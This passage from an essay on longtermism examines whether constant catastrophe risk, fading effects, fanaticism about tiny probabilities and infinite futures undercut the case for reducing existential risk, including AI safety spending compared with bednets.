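Now suppose we can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but cannot affect later risks. Our chance of survival rises by fq. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/q, so the gain is

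fq × v/q = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less of a future to save, and these effects balance exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%.

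In the bednets comparison, if the risk stayed at 20% per century, AI safety spending would save about 0.05 lives per $100. That is still twice as many as bednets save, but 2,000 times fewer than under the restricted estimate.

Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions strengthen the case for reducing existential risk mainly for people who already think the risk is low. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%. Without that growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the present century's value at 20% risk. He suggests that critics of longtermism may therefore not need pure time preference, because a high risk of catastrophe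 already lowers the expected value of the future.

*The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 essay on the same forum, estimates how long such a future might be. It argues that the present can hardly be more than ten times as dangerous as the long-run average, and puts the long-run catastrophe rate at 1 in 10,000 a year. Risk would persist because old threats would remain, new technologies would create others, and dangerous tools would become easier to get. If today's higher risk lasts a century and falls to the long-run rate over the following century, humanity can expect another 8,200 years, with about a trillion people still to be born.

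Even with only a trillion future people, 1% of the restricted estimate, AI safety would save about one life per $100, 40 times as many as bednets would for the same money. The essay's author objects that this comparison leaves out the descendants of people whom bednets save, an average of 93 each over 8,200 years. Counting them would put bednets ahead, at more than two lives per $100. But as one commenter replied, if a population tends to grow back to what its surroundings can support, other families will replace most of the lost descendants within a few generations, which is impossible after extinction.

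### Uncertainty about the rate

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit argument for governments, objected in a comment on the essay that the catastrophe rate may fall close to zero within a few centuries. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and aligned AI systems could block hostile ones and enforce treaties between states. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of becoming this safe, and estimates that the risk would then be about one in a million per century. Even a 50% chance of that gives an expected future of about 50 million years. To expect a future of only about 8,200 years, one must be almost certain that humanity will never become this safe.

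Shulman also appealed to a result by the economist Martin Weitzman. When we don't know which constant rate is correct, we should work out the discounted value at each rate and then average the values. Averaging the rates first gives the wrong answer. Suppose you have 90% credence in a catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000 a year and 10% credence in a rate of 1 in a million. The expected length of the future is

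0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900 years.

The average of the two rates is about 0.09%, which would give only about 1,100 years. The average is misleading because the higher rate becomes less likely the longer humanity survives. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, humanity would almost certainly be gone after 10,000 years. If people are still here then, the lower rate is almost certainly the true one, and they should use it from then on. The effective rate therefore falls towards the lowest one we consider possible, which is why Greaves describes Weitzman's argument as a case for a declining discount rate. Ord concludes that we should discount the distant future as if we lived in the safest world we find plausible.

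Uncertainty alone, though, doesn't overturn Thorstad's result. If the risk is constant but we don't know its level, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv whether the level is high or low, so it is worth fv on average. If the risk is low, the future is likely to be long, but there is little risk this century to remove. The longtermist needs the risk to be high now and likely to be low afterwards.

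Suppose advanced AI poses a single danger this century, and either of the two rates may apply once it has passed. Reducing that danger by one percentage point is worth 1% of 100,900 years, or about 1,000 years. That is ten times the value of removing all of this century's risk in Thorstad's model.

### How soon, and how far, the risk must fall

The idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period is known as the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad grants that it could make reducing existential risk enormously valuable, but only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. He assumes a 20% risk per century while the danger lasts, and calculates how many centuries of value we would gain by removing a tenth of this century's risk:

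| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it, so it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterward. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should put great effort into surviving if the danger will be over after the weekend, but if it will last a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

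Thorstad then examines three reasons for expecting a large early fall in risk. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater international unity, for example, would lead governments to consider the safety of all people instead of only their own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so their governments would each consider at most twenty times as many people as before.

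Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century. It might not protect us from a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach Mars.

Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model most seriously. In it, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, until the risk falls towards zero. But the risk in that model comes from consumption, whereas longtermists worry most about dangers from new technology. The result also requires societies to spend the best possible amount on safety, though countries have an incentive to leave that spending to others.

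These are good reasons to doubt that growing wiser, richer or more spread out will be enough. But Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. His critics rely heavily on it. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that we may face the danger from superintelligence only once, or never if superintelligence is impossible, whereas the danger of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist. A constant yearly rate counts the danger from superintelligence every year in either case. The paper estimates a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and acknowledges that this is a personal judgement.

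The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, criticises a related paper of Thorstad's in a similar way. If there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring existential risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance that, after we prevent one catastrophe, nothing else would destroy us before then, preventing that catastrophe is about a hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were guaranteed. Bentham's Bulldog applies this to futures with as many as 10⁵² people, where a factor of 100 makes little difference. The factor matters more on the restricted estimate, where AI safety would fall from 100 lives per $100 to one, still 40 times as many as bednets.

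The calculation depends on the two figures of 10%, which are illustrations, not estimates from evidence. As a commenter on the post pointed out, it also adds a premise to the argument for reducing existential risk. Besides the dangerous technology and large future population that the original argument required, the new one requires a technology that can protect us from nearly every other danger, so it will not persuade people who don't expect superintelligence.

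### When effects fade although humanity survives

An action can lose its effect on the future even if humanity survives. For example, a country that adopts a good constitution may lose it in a coup, or might have adopted a similar one a few years later anyway. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks whether effects fade so quickly that we should concentrate on the near future.

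Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he expects to provide 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk, which slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. From the second option, he counts only the benefits after that date. They continue until an event makes it irrelevant whether humanity survived the first thousand years. That event could be a later catastrophe that destroys humanity anyway, or the arrival of another civilisation, from elsewhere or through evolution on Earth, that would have taken our place if we had died out.

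If such events happen at a constant yearly rate λ (lambda), the expected benefit is

p × ∫ v(t) · e^(−λt) dt

where p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first thousand years, and v(t) is the yearly value of having a civilisation t years after that. The rate λ works just like a discount rate, although it has nothing to do with pure time preference.

Tarsney deliberately chooses a very low value for p. He assumes that humanity would raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to that goal for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

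If humanity stays on Earth and keeps producing about 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the $1 million yields an expected 0.00012 healthy years annually. That effect would have to last about 83 million years to match spending the money on public health. So λ must be below about 0.000000012 a year, and Tarsney thinks the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone exceed that.

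The result is very different if humanity settles space. Tarsney supposes that settlers spread out in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and that an average of 300 million people live around each star. Reducing existential risk then has a larger benefit than public health if λ is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1 in 7,400. The benefit is about three times that of public health at 1 in 10,000 a year, and about 33,000 times at 1 in 100,000. Even at that rate, 99% of the benefit comes within about a million years, so Tarsney suggests that longtermists may have little reason to think in terms of billions of years.

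The threshold for an Earth-bound future depends heavily on p. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI safety, $1 million reduces the risk by 10⁻⁸, half a million times Tarsney's figure. If humanity were likely to survive the other dangers of the next thousand years, this would raise the threshold to about 0.6% a year, six times Stern's catastrophe rate. A longtermist therefore doesn't have to assume that we will settle space, but if she doesn't, she needs much more confidence that her money will reduce the risk.

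Tarsney also considers uncertainty about both space settlement and λ. He gives settlement a probability of 1 in 1,000. If it happens, he gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that λ is one in a million a year, and otherwise sets λ at 1 in 1,000. Reducing existential risk still does about 47 times as much expected good as public health. Nearly all of that advantage comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million probability, in which the $1 million has a 2-in-100-trillion chance of preventing an existential catastrophe.

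## Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Anyone who follows Tarsney's last calculation gives up 10,000 years of healthy life, mainly for about one chance in 50 quintillion of saving a civilisation that settles space and lasts. Many people who accept the argument up to this point reject this choice as fanatical. Fanaticism here means preferring a chance of a large enough gain to any certain modest gain, however small the chance.

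A zero rate of pure time preference makes the charge hard to avoid. If later lives keep their full weight, and each additional life adds as much value as the last, there is no limit to how much a future can be worth. A planner who ranks options by expected value will then accept a gamble with any chance of success, however small, if the future at stake is big enough.

In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill admit that saving the thousand seems at least permissible, and they regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply that avoiding fanaticism may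 have drawbacks that are too serious, and that the probabilities in real longtermist choices may not be small enough to raise the problem.

### From certainty to a long shot

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for one for a hundred years at 99.8%, and so on. Each swap seems worth taking. After 50,000 of them, her ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

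If each trade lowers the probability by more, it takes fewer trades to reach a tiny probability of enormous value. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, and each trade multiplies that number by ten but multiplies the probability of success by 0.99. After 69 trades, you have about an even chance of saving anyone. After 459, the chance is below 1%, and after 2,750 it is below one in a trillion.

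Anyone who refuses the last gamble must either reject at least one step along the way, no matter how large a prize it offers, or give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing such a step timidity.

The argument doesn't show that a quintillion lives is a large enough prize. Going from 1,000 lives to a quintillion in 2,750 steps increases the prize by only about 1.3% per step, and a cautious person might reasonably refuse to lower her odds by 1% for that. So someone can choose to save the thousand in Greaves and MacAskill's example and still be a fanatic about bigger prizes. But it is hard to defend the view that no prize would ever be large enough.

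One natural defence of it is that value has an upper limit. Suppose you are offered two bets on a coin toss. The first gives you ten billion more years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion happy years would bring you close enough to the limit, you should choose the first bet, because the extra happy years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away. It is hard to blame this result on our trouble with small probabilities, because the example doesn't involve any.

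A limit also makes our choices depend on events we cannot affect. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world is already close to the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost no value.

### Wilkinson's defence

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the fanatical conclusion. In its main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or pay for research that has perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson argues that the research is better, although his own intuition is that we should save the person.

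He doubts that we should trust intuition here, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. This is a good reason to distrust quick reactions, but it doesn't show that people are wrong when they understand the odds and still refuse the gamble.

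His arguments about consistency are stronger. Suppose someone would always save a thousand people for certain rather than take a one-in-a-trillion gamble, however large the prize. If she would take such a gamble over saving one person for certain, then multiplying both payoffs by a thousand reverses her choice, even though nothing else has changed. If she would instead refuse every such gamble for any certain good, however small, then somewhere between certainty and one in a trillion there must be two almost identical probabilities such that she prefers a trivial good at the higher one to any prize at the lower one.

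Someone who believes value has an upper limit can accept that scale matters but hold that each addition counts for less, just as a thousandth apple is worth less to us than the first. Wilkinson answers that this makes sense for apples but not for value itself. On the total view, the thousandth life adds as much as the first.

Another of his arguments concerns the ancient Indus Valley. We don't know how well people lived there, so we are unsure of the total value of the world's history. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough, a sure gain today barely raises the chance that the total reaches any given level, while a long shot with a big enough prize raises it more. An option that gives a higher chance of reaching each level is surely better, so even an opponent of fanaticism must choose the long shot. Yet if she learned exactly how much value the Indus Valley had contained, she would choose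 the sure gain, whatever the amount. It seems irrational to make a choice that she already knows she would reverse if she learned more.

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. The principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism if we allow gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The best-known example is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on indefinitely. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value prefers it to any of its possible outcomes. If she is given one of two such gambles, she knows before she starts that, whatever the result, she will want to exchange it for the other, unplayed gamble. Wilkinson can avoid the conflict by applying his principle only to gambles with finitely many outcomes,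 but he then needs a reason for that restriction.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived versions of it. The simplest version fails because almost any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of many tiny chances, each of a slightly different ten years, so someone who ignored every tiny chance would ignore the 50% chance too.

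Beckstead and Thomas set out a better version, tail discounting, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a threshold probability, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of description, but the value of a gamble can change abruptly at the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. A gamble just above the threshold can still beat any certain good if the prize is large enough.

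Tail discounting also does little to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. Such work usually moves a small amount of probability between two outcomes that are already fairly likely. Someone with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would still give full weight to a cut in the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.999%, because extinction is far too likely for her to ignore. Kosonen also argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that longtermism can survive discounting small probabilities.

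A critic would therefore have to ignore small changes in probability too. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that a general rule of this kind can make our preferences circular. Imagine a wheel with a million equally likely slots, each standing for a possible future. Someone offers you a trade that saves one more person in every slot but loses a million lives in one of them. You accept, because you always prefer a sure gain to a one-in-a-million change. You then accept the same trade for each of the other slots in turn. By the end, every slot has gained a million lives and lost a million, so you are back where you began, even though you preferred each step to the one before.

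In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. He argues that, in practice, any reasonable view must very often rank options by expected value, though we keep some freedom in sufficiently extreme cases. His reason, which resembles the Indus Valley argument, is that we are very uncertain how much value the rest of the universe contains. Wilkinson cites earlier work in which Tarsney argued that we must rank options this way in many cases with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and probably much lower.

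### How small the real probabilities are

Greaves and MacAskill compare longtermist spending with everyday precautions. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Under their assumptions, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

At those odds, the stakes don't have to be astronomical. Bednets would save about 250,000 people for the same money, so the two options do equal expected good if preventing the catastrophe would save 25 billion lives, about three times the number of people alive today.

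Other longtermist projects are much less likely to prevent extinction. Thornley reports in his *Summary* of the paper that spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would lower the risk of extinction this century by 1 in 300 billion. Spending $250 billion on pandemics would lower it by about 1 in 2.2 million. Pandemic spending comes close to the one-in-a-million standard, but asteroid detection falls short by a factor of 300,000, even when a whole society pays for it. The reply therefore works best for AI safety, where the probabilities depend most on judgement.

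A single donor also has a much smaller chance of making a difference. If $1 billion buys a 1 in 100,000 chance, $10,000 buys a 1 in 10 billion chance. Greaves and MacAskill find this case less clear because they know of hardly any ordinary, sensible decisions that depend on such a small probability. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about 1 in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason.

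Still, it would be strange if a society ought to spend the $1 billion but none of the 100,000 people who could provide it ought to give their $10,000. If each of them ignored a 1 in 10 billion chance, together they would give up the 1 in 100,000 chance that seemed worth paying for. Greaves and MacAskill lean towards trusting our intuitions about the society and distrusting those about very small probabilities.

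Even when pooled, the $1 billion has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference. Wilkinson argues that maximising expected value is a good policy when many people make many separate decisions, because some unlikely gambles will succeed if people take enough of them. This argument is more convincing for seat belts, which save lives every year, than for extinction, where humanity gets only one attempt.

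### Whether discounting would help

Pure time preference might seem to solve this problem. If there is a limit to how good any one year can be, discounting at a constant rate also limits the value of the whole future, however long it lasts. A planner who discounts this way will therefore not accept ever worse odds for ever longer futures.

But she can still be fanatical about a large enough gain that comes soon. In the choice between saving a thousand lives and gambling on saving a quintillion, the gamble has a thousand times the expected value at any discount rate if both rescues would happen this year. At 1% a year, the gamble still has the higher expected value unless its benefits arrive more than about 690 years later.

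Where discounting prevents fanaticism, it makes the planner timid. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a steady future of a thousand years has more than 99.99% of the value of an endless one. She would therefore refuse to give up the thousand-year future for the endless one if the exchange added a 1 in 20,000 risk of getting nothing.

She would also turn down benefits that are almost certain but very distant, though nobody would call it fanatical to pursue them. The fanaticism objection is about how much weight to give small probabilities, while a discount rate adjusts only for when benefits occur.

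### Endless futures

With zero pure time preference, an endless future in which every year is equally good has infinite value. So does one in which every year is twice as good, so we cannot show that the second is better by adding up the value of each year. Comparing expected values fails too, because if there is any chance of such a future, the expected value of the world is infinite whether we spend our money on AI safety or on bednets.

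The same problem can arise even if humanity is certain to die out. Suppose the catastrophe rate is constant, and we think it equally likely to have any value between zero and 1% a year. Humanity's expected survival time is finite at every rate above zero. But if we average these survival times over the possible rates, as Weitzman recommended, the result is infinite, because the rates closest to zero contribute so much.

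Beckstead and Thomas show that infinite value is a particular problem for fanatics. Under weak assumptions, anyone who accepts fanaticism about finite gains must also prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to any finite good.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom set infinite populations aside, but he conceded in a footnote that if our actions could affect infinitely many people, utilitarians may have to compromise on their refusal to discount for time.

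The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond expressed this worry mathematically in the 1960s. Koopmans studied rankings of endless streams of consumption. He required a ranking to be continuous, which roughly means that very small changes to a stream never make its position jump. He also required that if two streams have the same consumption in the first year, removing that year from both leaves their order unchanged. He proved that any ranking that meets these and a few further conditions must sometimes favour earlier benefits over later ones.

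Diamond showed that no continuous ranking of endless futures can both treat all generations equally and count every gain to one generation as an improvement. Suppose that the first generation has a welfare level of 0, and that the levels of later generations include every fraction between 0 and 1. Now raise the first generation from 0 to 1. If all generations count equally, we can rearrange the levels of this generation and the 99 others at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 without making the future better or worse. One rearrangement gives each of the hundred 0.01 more than it had before the change. So the first generation's gain of 1 is only as good as a gain of 0.01 for each of a hundred generations. By the same reasoning, it is only as good as a gain of 0.001 for each of a thousand, or a millionth for each of a million. In a continuous ranking, these shrinking gains must approach no improvement,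 so the original gain, which is exactly as good as each of them, cannot count as an improvement.

Defenders of a zero rate can reply that we should give up the continuity condition. It measures a change by the largest gain to any one generation and ignores how many generations gain. A thousandth of a unit for each of a thousand generations adds up to a whole unit, so there is no reason to treat it as almost nothing.

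They can also compare endless futures without adding up all the welfare in each. On the overtaking criterion, which economists developed in the 1960s, one future is better than another if its running total of welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This correctly favours the future in which every year is twice as good. Defenders of the criterion must accept that two futures cannot be ranked if their totals keep overtaking each other for ever. In 1928 Ramsey had instead added up how far each moment fell short of the best attainable level of welfare, a sum that can be finite even when the future is endless.

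A positive rate of pure time preference would make many of these sums finite, but it would not help if the universe is infinitely large. Infinitely many people might then be alive at the same moment, and a discount for time would give them all the same weight.
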